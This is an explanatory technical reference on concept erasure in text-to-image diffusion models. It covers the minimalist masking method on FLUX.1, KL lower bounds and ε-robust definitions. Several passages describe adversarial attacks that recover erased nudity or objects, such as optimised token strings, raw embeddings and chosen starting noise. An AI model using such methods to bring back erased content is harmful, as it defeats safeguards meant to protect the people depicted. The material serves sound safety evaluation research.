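# Can a minimal edit provably remove a concept from a generative model when an adversary chooses the inputs?

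## What is concept unlearning in a generative model?

Concept unlearning, or concept erasure, means editing a trained generative model so that it stops producing a chosen thing, such as a cartoon character, a painter's style, a real person's face or nudity. Most of the work concerns text-to-image models, which make pictures from written descriptions. Developers train these models on very large collections of images that nobody has fully checked, so a finished model can usually draw things its developer doesn't want it to. Retraining without the offending images is too expensive to repeat for every new complaint. Filtering the outputs is easier, but some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it computes. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter, so the remaining option is to edit the model itself. *Erasing Concepts,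 Steering Generations*, a survey of the field by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), dates the surge of interest in this approach to 2023.

### From noise to picture

Many of these models are diffusion models. To train one, the developer adds varying amounts of random noise to real images and trains a neural network to predict the added noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and remove a little of it, over anything from a few dozen steps to a thousand. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) applies this process to a compressed form of the image instead of its pixels. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and the other expands the latent back into an image. The program does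 all the denoising on the latent, then passes the result through the second network once to produce the picture. Stable Diffusion, the model used in much of the research on erasure, works this way.

A separate network called a text encoder turns each token in the prompt (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Stable Diffusion typically uses the text half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

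Layers of cross-attention carry the embeddings into the picture. Each position in the half-formed image yields one vector, its query, and each token of the prompt yields two, a key and a value. The layer compares the query with every key, which gives a score per token, and a function named softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. What comes out at that position is the average of the values under those weights:

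Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q holds the queries, K the keys and V the values, and d is the length of a key. Suppose the prompt is "a horse in a field" and the weight on "horse" at some position is 0.8. Then the value vector of "horse" makes up four fifths of the layer's output there. Keys and values come from multiplying the embeddings by two fixed weight matrices, so changing those matrices changes what a word contributes to every picture. This makes them an obvious target, and several erasure methods edit them directly.

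A layer's activation is the vector it computes for a given input. Activations change with the prompt, the noise and the step, while weights stay the same. Several of the theorems on unlearning are about activations rather than weights.

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a variant, rectified flow. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, describe the training path as a straight line between an image x₀ and a sample of noise ε:

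z_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

At t = 0.25 the mixture is three quarters image and one quarter noise. The network learns a velocity, which is the direction and speed of travel at each point on the path. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise at t = 1 and moves towards t = 0 in small steps, each time adding the change in t multiplied by the velocity. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes each step as guided by the average of all the clean images that fit both the current noisy image and the prompt. This average is blurry early on because many images fit, but few fit later.

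A deterministic sampler gets all its randomness from the starting noise, whereas a stochastic sampler also injects fresh noise along the way, as *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) explains. The two can still give the same overall spread of images, so the difference is more in how one runs the model than in what it has learned. A deterministic sampler is convenient for an attacker because the prompt and the starting noise together fix the picture. Someone who can choose both, and who finds a combination that brings back an erased character, can bring it back every time.

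Newer models also combine text and images differently. *TIDE* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current leading models use Stable Diffusion 3's design, which puts text and image tokens into one sequence and lets them all attend to each other. Text still has its own key and value matrices, but after the first block these no longer act on a fixed embedding of the word "horse", because the text features have already mixed with image features. Methods built around the older cross-attention layers therefore do not carry over directly, and a result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not hold for FLUX.1.

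### What counts as a concept

Xie and colleagues use "concept" for any meaningful thing a model can generate, from the Eiffel Tower to "freedom". They illustrate erasure with an object (a car), a style (Van Gogh's) and a person (the actress Emma Watson). Researchers work with a set of prompts that should produce the concept and a detector that checks whether an image contains it, because the model doesn't store the concept as a separate item that they could look up and delete.

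In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, the paper that prompted this report, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove guns from FLUX.1. They had a language model write prompts about guns, with "rifle", "pistol", "firearm" and "machine gun" as variations, and checked the results with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. In that experiment, a gun is whatever LLaVA recognises as one in the images those prompts produce.

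The boundaries of a concept are vague, in different ways for objects, styles and people. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, point out that the prompt "a jockey at the racetrack" can produce a horse without naming one. A list of horse prompts therefore needs more than those containing the word "horse", but it is hard to say where the list should end, and the edited model is supposed to keep the ability to draw a donkey. Styles overlap by nature. Zhang and colleagues treat Picasso and Cubism as two separate targets, though no obvious line divides a Cubist Picasso from Cubism. Portraits of Emma Watson shade by degrees into portraits of a woman who looks rather like her, and the detector's threshold determines which ones count as Watson.

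For fictional characters, the boundary of the concept is also a legal question. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use Spiderman as an example in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Removing the copyrighted pictures would leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything to do with spiders, comic books, red, blue and the human form would probably work, but it would ruin the model.

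Even a detector built for a single concept can give different results depending on how it defines that concept. To test for nudity, Zhang and colleagues used two versions of the NudeNet detector with different lists of what counts. The list for several of the adversarial tests includes bare male chests, but the list for the baseline comparisons doesn't, so the same picture of a shirtless man could pass one test and fail the other. Their figures for art styles also need care. On the unedited FLUX.1, the detector found the requested style in only 37% of images, against 100% for objects and for comic-book characters. They attribute this to FLUX.1 having already lost many styles before their edit, but a detector that is bad at recognising styles would produce the same low number. Either way, failing to find a style after the edit is weaker evidence that the edit removed it, because the detector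 often didn't find the style beforehand.

### How the methods work

Closed-form methods calculate new weights directly, without training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes them as generally solving a least-squares problem to find weights that map the target's embedding to a harmless output while changing the outputs for other embeddings as little as possible. Unified Concept Editing, the best-known example, applies this to the cross-attention matrices described above.

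Fine-tuning methods train the model further on a new objective. Erased Stable Diffusion pushes the network's noise predictions for the target concept away from the original ones. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) summarises Concept Ablation as mapping the target towards a generic anchor, so that a request for a particular thing produces an ordinary member of the same category.

Masking switches off parts of the network. Zhang and colleagues learn a mask of zeros and ones and multiply it into the model, so that each neuron either keeps its old weights or drops out. They would have preferred to mask individual weights, but FLUX.1 has 12 billion of them, so they masked neurons instead. They got their best results from masking the feed-forward and normalisation layers rather than attention.

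Some methods intervene during generation and leave the model's weights unchanged. SAFREE, for example, shifts the prompt's embedding away from directions associated with the target concept, and Safe Latent Diffusion steers the denoising steps. Researchers count these as erasure methods, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the original model without the intervention.

### Three goals, one word

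Before the term was applied to image models, "unlearning" meant removing the influence of particular training examples from a model, and the two meanings are easily confused. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and computer scientists began to ask what this implies for a model already trained on that data. The surest way to remove the data's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it. Other methods use less computation, and some come with a proof that the result is statistically close to retraining (certified data unlearning).

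Removing a concept, unlike removing training data, aims to change what the model can produce, whichever examples taught it to do so. Bogen and colleagues say the two aims have little to do with each other. A model retrained without every identifiable picture of Spiderman may still draw something close to him by generalising from the remaining data. If a model is instead edited so that it no longer draws him, it has still learned from the pictures, and the edit would hardly satisfy a law that required their removal.

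Refusing a request also differs from unlearning. An image service may check the prompt before passing it to the model, or check the picture before showing it to the user, and decline the request. This leaves the model's abilities unchanged. The system has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the filter itself must contain information about what he looks like.

Researchers disagree on where to draw these lines. Bogen and colleagues group concept edits and filters together as "output suppression", and say that neither has much to do with unlearning. Xie and colleagues separate concept erasure from machine unlearning, and use the latter term only for training data. Zhang and colleagues use "erasure" and "unlearning" as synonyms. What a guarantee covers depends on its goal. A proof about training data compares the model with one that never saw the data, while a proof about a concept has to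 address the images the model generates.

### Two measures and the question

Two pieces of mathematics come up again and again. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. One draws samples from the first distribution, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the first divided by its probability under the second, and averages. Say that for some prompt the original model draws a horse half of the time and the edited model one time in ten. The divergence of the original from the edited model is then

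0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 0.51

in units named nats. Swapping the order of the two gives about 0.37, so it matters which model comes first. It matters even more when removal is complete. If the edited model never draws a horse at all, the first figure becomes infinite, because the ratio then has a zero at the bottom, while the second is a modest 0.69.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input, so it also limits how small an input change can be if it is to produce a given change in output. Suppose a function maps an activation to the probability that the finished picture shows a horse, and its Lipschitz constant is 2. Moving the activation by 0.1 can then change the probability by at most 0.2, and an edit that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 must move the activation by at least 0.4.

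Zhang and colleagues say they aim to change the target just enough to make it unrecognisable and ideally to change nothing else, and they measure the change on the finished images. They end a short appendix on limitations, mostly about software, by calling "the theoretical limits of minimalist concept unlearning, particularly in adversarial settings" an open question. They do not say what form a limit would take or what the adversary is allowed to do.

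Keeping an edit minimal is in tension with removing a concept, because a minimal edit preserves as much of the original model as it can, and the original model could draw the target concept. To state the question exactly, we must specify the target concept, a detector for it, a measure of the distance between two models, and the kind of input (prompts, embeddings or starting noise) that an adversary may choose freely without changing the weights. The minimal edit is the one that removes the target at the least distance from the original model. The question is whether anyone can prove that the edited model shows the target with probability at most some small ε for every input the adversary is allowed to choose.

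## What does it mean to change a model as little as possible?

Whether an edit is minimal depends on what we measure. Editing a model's weights changes its activations, which changes the images it generates. We can measure the distance between the original and edited models in their weights, activations or images, and an edit that is small by one measure can be large by another.

### Weights, activations and outputs

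Weight distance, the sum of the squared differences between the old and new weights, is the easiest measure to compute because it needs no prompts. But it counts every weight equally, and some matter far more than others. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a single weight to zero in Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. Its score on a set of four-choice science questions fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, roughly the score from guessing, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 8 to infinity. Earlier work had located this weight by tracing unusual spikes in the activations. Zeroing two of the largest weights in each of five other models had little effect. One of the five, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has larger top weights than OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), yet removing two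 weights ruined OLMo-1B and left Qwen unchanged.

A large change to a model's weights can leave its output unchanged. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron, whose activation is the input times a, and the output is that activation times b. Changing a from 1 to 100 and b from 1 to 0.01 makes the activation a hundred times larger but leaves the output the same for every input. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls the set of all weight settings that compute the same function a "neutral space". This set is vast in a large network, because swapping any two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output.

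Activation distance has the same weakness. If a is 0.01 and b is 100, changing the activation by 0.01 changes the output by 1. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports something similar in two real image models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, where a few dimensions of the activations take far larger values than the rest. Disturbing those few spoils the picture's fine detail but leaves its subject mostly intact, while disturbing the others has little effect. An edit could therefore move the activations a long way without removing a concept.

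Output distance avoids these problems, but it requires choosing the inputs on which to compare the two models. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, measure it as the average squared difference between two networks' outputs over a sample of ordinary inputs. They trained a small image classifier from three random starting points. The weights began far apart and moved further apart, but the outputs began almost together and followed nearly the same path for the first part of training. For most of one network's training, the epochs (passes through the data) that changed the weights more tended to change the outputs less. They also found that a few hundred examples are enough to estimate the output distance to within a few per cent. Such a small sample is convenient for an engineer but not much help against an adversary, because an average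 over a few hundred ordinary inputs gives almost no information about how the models differ on a strange one.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give some evidence in *RL's Razor* on which distance best predicts the damage an edit does. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. When they fitted a curve to predict forgetting from each distance, the KL divergence of the original from the retrained model, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation. Changes in activations explained 52 to 55%, and changes in weights explained 34 to 58%, even when they scaled each change by the weight's estimated importance to the clothing task.

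The result holds less well in larger models. In the original paper's language-model experiments, the figure for KL dropped to 71%. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) checked the relation on two other language models and found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset. On the other dataset the correlation was often negative, so more divergence went with less forgetting. Each correlation uses only six data points, too few to overturn the original result. Output divergence still looks like the best of the three measures, though the strong evidence for it comes from a toy experiment.

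### Deriving the minimalist objective

Zhang and colleagues compare finished images, so theirs is an output distance. Write θ′ for the original weights, θ for the edited ones, c for a prompt and x₀ for a finished image. C_R is the set of prompts for the concept to remove, and C_N is a set of neutral prompts. They look for the θ that minimises

E over c in C_R and x₀ ~ p_θ(x₀|c) of [ log p_θ(c|x₀) ] + β · E over c in C_N of [ KL( p_θ′(x₀|c) ‖ p_θ(x₀|c) ) ]

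where E stands for an average. The first part is the erasure term. Suppose the edited model draws a picture for the prompt "a rifle on a table". Then p_θ(c|x₀) is the probability, by the edited model's own lights, that this picture came from that prompt, and a good edit makes it small. No outside detector enters the objective; LLaVA and NudeNet come in only when they test the result. The second part is the preservation term, which grows as the edited model's pictures for neutral prompts drift from the original's. The number β sets how much preservation counts.

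An image generator can't readily compute the probability of a prompt given a picture, so they turn it round with Bayes' rule:

log p_θ(c|x₀) = log p_θ(x₀|c) − log p_θ(x₀) + log p(c)

The last term doesn't depend on the edit, so it drops out. The middle one involves p_θ(x₀), the spread of pictures that the edited model draws when no prompt steers it. They replace this with the original model's spread for an empty prompt, ∅, on the assumption that the weights stay mostly unchanged. The erasure term is then, apart from a constant,

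KL( p_θ(x₀|c) ‖ p_θ′(x₀|∅) )

This assumption matters more to the argument than its one line in the appendix suggests. Without it, the term would compare the edited model's pictures for "rifle" with its pictures in general, so a model that drew rifles for every prompt would get a perfect score. Comparing with the original model's pictures rules that out. But the stated reason for the assumption, "mostly unchanged weights", is weak, because changing a single weight can ruin Mistral-7B's output. Using the original model also changes the goal. An edit that minimised the new term perfectly would make the model respond to "rifle" with whatever the original model draws without a prompt. If one in a hundred of those pictures shows a gun, so would one in a hundred of the edited model's pictures for "rifle".

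Both terms are now KL divergences between distributions of finished images, which nobody can compute directly for a model of this size. Zhang and colleagues bring in the starting noise, x_T. Both models draw it from the same distribution, and the chain rule for KL then gives

KL( p_θ′(x₀|c) ‖ p_θ(x₀|c) ) ≤ E over x_T of [ KL( p_θ′(x₀|x_T, c) ‖ p_θ(x₀|x_T, c) ) ]

The right-hand side compares the pictures the two models produce from the same starting noise, and it can be much larger than the left. If the edited model produced the same collection of pictures but matched them to different starting noise, the left side would be zero but the right side would not. So the method preserves the individual picture produced from each starting noise, which is stricter than preserving the overall distribution of pictures.

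One obstacle remains. FLUX.1's sampler is deterministic, so for a given prompt and noise the model produces a single image, F_θ(x_T, c). The KL divergence between two different single points is infinite. To get round this, they treat each image as the centre of a narrow Gaussian cloud with variance σ² in every direction. Between two such clouds of equal width, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by 2σ². (Their derivation swaps the order of the two models at this step, which does no harm because the formula is symmetric when the widths are equal.) Dropping the common factor 1/(2σ²) leaves the loss they train on:

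L = E over c in C_R and x_T of ‖F_θ(x_T, c) − F_θ′(x_T, ∅)‖² + β · E over c in C_N and x_T of ‖F_θ(x_T, c) − F_θ′(x_T, c)‖²

Both models start from the same noise. The edit pushes the edited model's picture for "rifle" towards the picture the original model makes with no prompt, and keeps its pictures for neutral prompts unchanged.

The width σ is chosen for convenience and has no true value. Two images at distance 1 are 50 nats apart if σ is 0.1 and 5,000 nats apart if σ is 0.01. The choice doesn't affect training, because σ scales both terms of the loss equally, but it does mean that a low loss doesn't give a definite bound in nats. Ordinary diffusion models add Gaussian noise at every sampling step, so a similar loss can be derived for them without assuming a Gaussian cloud of width σ around each image.

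"Minimalist" also applies to less of the method than one might expect, because the preservation term covers only neutral prompts. For a prompt such as "a SWAT officer with a gun breaching a door", the derived loss pulls the whole picture, including the officer and the door, towards an unprompted one. The training procedure looks more sensible than the formula here. It pairs each unsafe prompt with a corresponding neutral one, and a filter keeps only the pairs whose backgrounds look alike, so that the concept accounts for most of the difference. The edited model still showed nudity on 28% of ordinary test prompts without this filter, compared with 4% with it.

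Finally, β makes this a penalty method. Minimizing the loss trades removal against preservation at a fixed rate, rather than finding the least change that removes the target. The loss sets no limit on how much of the target may remain. With β = 0.01, the value they use, a squared error on a target prompt counts a hundred times as much as the same error on a neutral one.

### The last picture or every step

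Many earlier methods compare the two models at each denoising step. Zhang and colleagues show that their own formulation yields a loss of this kind if one replaces the finished image with the whole sequence of intermediate images. Writing f_θ for a single step, the erasure part becomes a sum over steps of

‖f_θ(x_{i+1}, c) − f_θ′(x_{i+1}, ∅)‖²

and the preservation part changes in the same way. Two models can reach the same picture by different routes, and a per-step loss penalises the difference in route. The KL divergence between whole sequences is never smaller than the divergence between final images, so a loss on the final image gives the edit more room.

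They also argue informally that a per-step loss leads to worse erasure because it is noisier, being a sum of many averages estimated from samples. Their comparison with two per-step methods, Erased Stable Diffusion and Concept Ablation, doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, since those methods fine-tune the weights while theirs switches neurons off. A fair test would train the same mask with both losses.

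To train on the final image, the program must carry the gradient back through the whole generation process. To fit this into memory, it stores only the output of each step on the way forward and recomputes the rest on the way back.

### Why a mask

The loss doesn't specify how to change the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning could minimise it. Zhang and colleagues use a mask instead because they suspect that fine-tuning tends to hide a concept from the usual prompts without removing it. They think a concept resides in the connections between neurons, so cutting connections should remove it more thoroughly. The edited weights are θ = M ⊙ θ′, where M is the mask and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of the mask must be zero or one, which gradient descent can't optimise directly, so they train a continuous version and round it at the end.

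Switching off a neuron is a large change to the weights, because it zeroes every weight attached to that neuron, whereas fine-tuning might have changed each one only slightly. The method minimizes change only in the images the model generates. A mask can also only remove neurons, which limits the models it can produce, and the best of these may be much worse than the best possible model.

The results depended heavily on which layers they masked. Masking only the feed-forward layers left nudity on 58% of ordinary prompts, close to the unedited model's 64%, and gave the worst image quality of the four options they tried. Masking only the normalisation layers left it on 28%, and masking both left it on 4%, with better image quality than masking either alone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a concept sits in one set of neurons, and they don't explain why the combination works.

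### What the ideal edit would cost

The calculation below finds the smallest change that would remove the concept if an editor could choose any distribution of pictures, unconstrained by the network. Zhang and colleagues don't work out this case, so the calculation is this reference's own. It applies a standard result called the information projection.

Fix a prompt and let the detector sort the original model's pictures into those that show the target, a share q, and those that don't. The edited model shows the target in a share s. Measure the divergence from new to old, with the edited model first. It splits exactly into three parts:

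KL(new ‖ old) = k(s, q) + s · KL(within target pictures) + (1 − s) · KL(within other pictures)

k(s, q) = s · ln(s/q) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − q))

The function k is the binary KL divergence, which depends only on the two shares, s and q. The other two parts can't be negative, and they are zero if the edited model keeps the relative frequencies of the pictures inside each group. Since k rises as s falls below q, any edit that cuts the share from q to ε or less changes the model by at least k(ε, q). Reweighting achieves this minimum by multiplying the probability of every target picture by ε/q and that of every other picture by (1 − ε)/(1 − q).

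The reweighted distribution is the information projection of the original onto the set of distributions that produce the target with probability at most ε. *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019) defines the projection as the nearest member, in KL divergence, of a closed and convex set. It also states that any other member's divergence from the original is at least the projection's divergence from the original plus the member's own divergence from the projection. This last term is the unnecessary part of the change. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) treats the general problem of limiting an average, which includes capping the target's probability. *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics* (2026) describes how a limit on an average leads to exponential reweighting and an outright ban leads to conditioning.

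Conditioning is the case ε = 0. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a finite set of outputs, that the nearest distribution with no forbidden outputs is the one produced by rejection sampling, which draws from the original model and redraws whenever the output is forbidden. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) states the same for continuous outputs, the natural setting for images. The distance from the original is −ln(1 − q). The ideal minimal edit therefore behaves exactly like an unedited model with a filter that redraws rejected pictures. Its one advantage over the filter is that a user can't leave it out.

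The table gives the least cost in nats for several cases, in both orders.

| Share before (q) | Share after (ε) | New to old | Old to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 1.02 | infinite |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 4.25 | 3.13 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 4.61 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | infinite |

When the change is measured from the new model to the old, removing the target entirely requires little more change than removing most of it. The change is large when the original model's share of pictures showing the target, q, is high. At q = 0.64 the redrawing filter needs on average 2.8 attempts per picture, and at q = 0.99 it needs a hundred. If the original model shows the target every time, there is nothing left to reweight and the change is infinite in this order too. The 100% that LLaVA recorded for objects and characters on the unedited FLUX.1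 may slightly overstate the true share, but for prompts like these the edited model would have to draw pictures that the original hardly ever draws.

The same reweighting also minimizes the divergence taken in the opposite order, with the original model first, but that divergence is infinite for complete removal whenever q is above zero. Zhang and colleagues' preservation term uses this order. Consider a neutral prompt such as "a soldier on patrol", for which the original model sometimes draws a gun. Read literally, the preservation term rules out any edit that removes guns from these pictures altogether, even if they appeared in only one of a thousand. The training loss that implements the term does not rule out such edits, because it uses the squared difference between pictures, which is finite even between a soldier with a rifle and one without, since the Gaussian distributions overlap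 everywhere.

All this gives a lower bound on the change, and a real edit may have to change the model much more. All prompts share the same weights, so an editor can't freely reweight the pictures for one prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a common form of reinforcement learning finds the nearest distribution a model can represent, but only for families of distributions with a convenient geometry, which they concede neural networks generally lack. The lower bound also depends on the detector, because pictures of the target that it misses count as harmless. The smallest edit that cuts the detected share from 64% to 4% makes those missed pictures about 2.7 times as common, along with all the other undetected ones.

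### What happened on FLUX.1

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that needs only a few generation steps. For each erasure, they used 20 target prompts and 400 training steps on one GPU. The neutral prompts came from a public set of image captions. When they used only one target prompt, nudity remained on 41% of ordinary test prompts and image quality collapsed. With 16 target prompts, nudity remained on 16%.

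With all 20, the figure was 4%, against 64% before the edit. The best of the five alternatives tested left 22%. By the calculation above, going from 64% to 4% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.83 nats from the new model to the old. This bound also holds for averages over many prompts, because k is convex. Some of the test prompts ask for bathers in clothes or statues that cover themselves, which may be part of why the figure for the unedited model was only 64%.

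Objects were much harder to remove. After the edit, LLaVA still detected the gun, knife or drug in 43% of pictures. The alternatives did worse, at 78 to 90%, but a model that produces the forbidden object on nearly half of plain requests still has the concept by any ordinary standard. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the small size of these objects. Characters such as Hulk and Batman still appeared in 10% of pictures after the minimalist edit and 11% after Concept Ablation, but Concept Ablation did far more damage. It raised FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from a set of real ones, from 40.4 to 96.5, while the minimalist edit raised it to 44.4.

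These numbers support the claim that the method keeps the model usable, but not that it makes the smallest change. An alternative, EAP, had a slightly lower FID on both objects and characters, though it left about 80% of the targets in place. After the minimalist edit, the pictures measured scored between 0.41 and 0.51 for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, so they changed a good deal. Zhang and colleagues also had to adapt the older methods to FLUX.1 themselves, and say that a lack of time and resources limited how much they could tune some of them.

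They then tested nudity removal again, using prompts meant to defeat erasure. Ring-A-Bell searches for odd strings of words that bring back a removed concept. On three sets of its prompts, the edited model produced nudity 12 to 19% of the time, compared with 79 to 83% for the unedited model. The rate fell from 47% to 19% on prompts from another attack, P4D, and from 30% to 9% on I2P, a collection of prompts from real users. All the alternatives did worse on every set.

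However, the attack prompts came from public collections, and nobody had optimised them against the edited FLUX.1, so these were not adaptive tests. Prompts from a further attack, MMA-Diffusion, produced nudity in only 9% of the *unedited* model's pictures. The edit reduced this to 0.4%, but prompts that mostly fail against an unprotected model are a weak test of a protected one. An attacker with a copy of the edited weights could search for new prompts, and these experiments don't measure how often that search would succeed.

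The objective doesn't fill the gap, since both of its terms are averages over prompts and starting noise. A hundred equally likely prompts could have an average detection rate of 4% because each produces nudity in one picture out of 25, or because four produce it every time and the other 96 never do. In the second case, an adversary who can choose the prompt needs only one of those four. ε-robust removal requires the rate to stay below ε on the worst prompt an adversary may choose, and lowering the average over 20 training prompts doesn't limit the rate on that worst prompt.

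## What would a proof of removal have to show, and has anyone given one?

A proof of removal has to hold for the worst input an adversary may choose. Wang and colleagues define ε-robust unlearning for text prompts, and the same definition works for other kinds of input. Let A be the set of inputs the adversary may choose from, G the edited model, ξ the noise that the sampler draws at random, and D the detector, which returns 1 when it finds the target concept in a picture. The edited model achieves ε-robust removal if

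for every u in A: Pr over ξ of [ D(G(u, ξ)) = 1 ] ≤ ε

The order matters. The adversary picks u first, knowing the model, and only then does chance pick the noise.

The definition covers only the images a model produces, not its weights. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that unlearning guarantees in general should be about outputs, because users and model owners care about what a model produces, regardless of how close its weights are to those of a retrained model. The definition is easy to satisfy on its own, since a model that returns a grey square for every prompt has ε = 0. The difficulty is in achieving a small ε with a minimal edit.

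Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always brings the concept back and the others never do. The average failure rate is 0.01%, but an adversary who knows that prompt always succeeds, so the definition holds only with ε = 1. A low average still limits how common bad prompts can be. If the average is 0.01%, at most one prompt in a hundred can fail more than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues' definition covers every prompt, but in their experiments they estimate ε from an average over about 200 pictures per target, generated from indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack".

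A small ε can also mislead, because it is a rate per picture. If ε is 0.1% and a user generates 1,000 pictures from the same prompt, the chance of getting the target at least once can be as high as 63%.

### What the adversary may choose

The weakest adversary writes ordinary text, as a customer of an image service would. A stronger one submits any sequence of tokens, including strings that nobody would write. Stable Diffusion's text encoder accepts up to 75 prompt tokens from a vocabulary of 49,408, which allows about 10^352 sequences. An adversary who runs the model on their own computer can skip the text encoder and feed an embedding straight into the image network. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding has 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers, and the adversary can set them to values that no text produces.

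Many programs also accept a picture as input, add noise to it, and have the model denoise the result. With very little noise, the model returns nearly the same picture, so a photograph of a rifle still comes back as one however well the edit worked. A guarantee against an adversary who chooses the picture must therefore require a minimum amount of noise or limit which pictures the adversary may submit.

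If the adversary also controls the starting noise and the sampler is deterministic, the probability in the definition is either zero or one. Any ε below one then requires that no allowed combination of prompt and noise produces the target.

A proof against one of these adversaries doesn't carry over to a stronger one, who can choose inputs that the proof doesn't cover. A proof for every sensible English sentence wouldn't rule out odd strings of tokens that still produce the target. A proof for all 10^352 token sequences would cover a finite number of points in the space of embeddings and none of the points between them. If a proof showed that every prompt produces the target at most 0.1% of the time, one starting noise in a thousand could still turn "a horse in a field" into a picture of a horse, and an adversary who can choose the noise would find one after about a thousand tries. A proof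 against a stronger adversary does carry over to a weaker one. For example, a proof for every embedding covers every prompt, because the text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding.

### What the detector misses

The definition also depends on the detector D, and no real detector is perfect. Wang and colleagues test theirs, a classifier built on CLIP, on labelled images of their five target concepts. It recognises 97.0% of the images that show the concept and wrongly flags 0.55% of those that don't.

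False alarms limit how small an ε anyone can demonstrate. Even if an edited model never drew a horse again, this detector would still flag about 16 pictures in 3,000. A tester could check those by hand, but then the claim would depend on the tester's judgement of what a horse is.

Misses matter more for safety. Wang and colleagues measured the detector's 3% miss rate on a fixed set of images. If that rate held on every input, the true rate of horses could be only slightly higher than the detected rate. But an adversary can search for inputs that produce horses the detector tends to miss, perhaps rough sketches or animals half hidden by a fence, and on those inputs the miss rate could be close to 100%. A proof about D would still be correct, but it would cover only what this classifier recognises.

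### What testing can prove

Testing can refute a claim of removal by finding a single prompt on which the model fails often enough. It can also support such a claim, within limits. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent samples is (1 − ε)^n, which is just under 5% for n = 3,000 and ε = 0.1%. So a tester who draws 3,000 independent samples and finds no failure can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

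The claim holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from. If the tester fixes a single prompt and draws 3,000 pictures with fresh noise each time, the result limits ε for that prompt only. If the tester draws a new prompt each time from a collection of user requests, the result limits the average over such requests. Neither result covers the prompt an adversary would look for. The tester cannot check every sequence, because a computer that tested a billion per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27 of the 10^352 possible sequences.

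Searching for bad prompts is a better use of the tester's time, but a failed search proves little, because a longer one may succeed. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attacked three edited versions of SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion. With 100 queries per attack, the success rate was 0% for all three. With 10,000 queries, it averaged 8% for Erased Stable Diffusion, 65% for Unified Concept Editing and 60% for a third method, and it was still rising.

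### Covering the inputs between the tests

Nobody can test every input, so a proof must extend the results from tested inputs to the rest. A Lipschitz constant L for the probability of generating the target would make this possible. If that probability is 0.1% at one embedding, it is at most 0.1% + L·r at every embedding within distance r. Enough test points could cover the whole region that the adversary may use.

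The first obstacle is self-attention, the kind of layer in which tokens exchange information. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the standard version has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that all existing upper bounds therefore restrict the inputs to a bounded set. An adversary who can set an embedding to any value can leave that set unless the program enforces the limit. Even with a fixed limit on the inputs' magnitude, the constant grows with the number of tokens n. According to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), it grows at worst in proportion to √n and on real data at least as fast as the fourth root of n. A sequence 64 times as long could therefore have a constant eight times as large, which is a problem for models that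 put text and image tokens into one long sequence.

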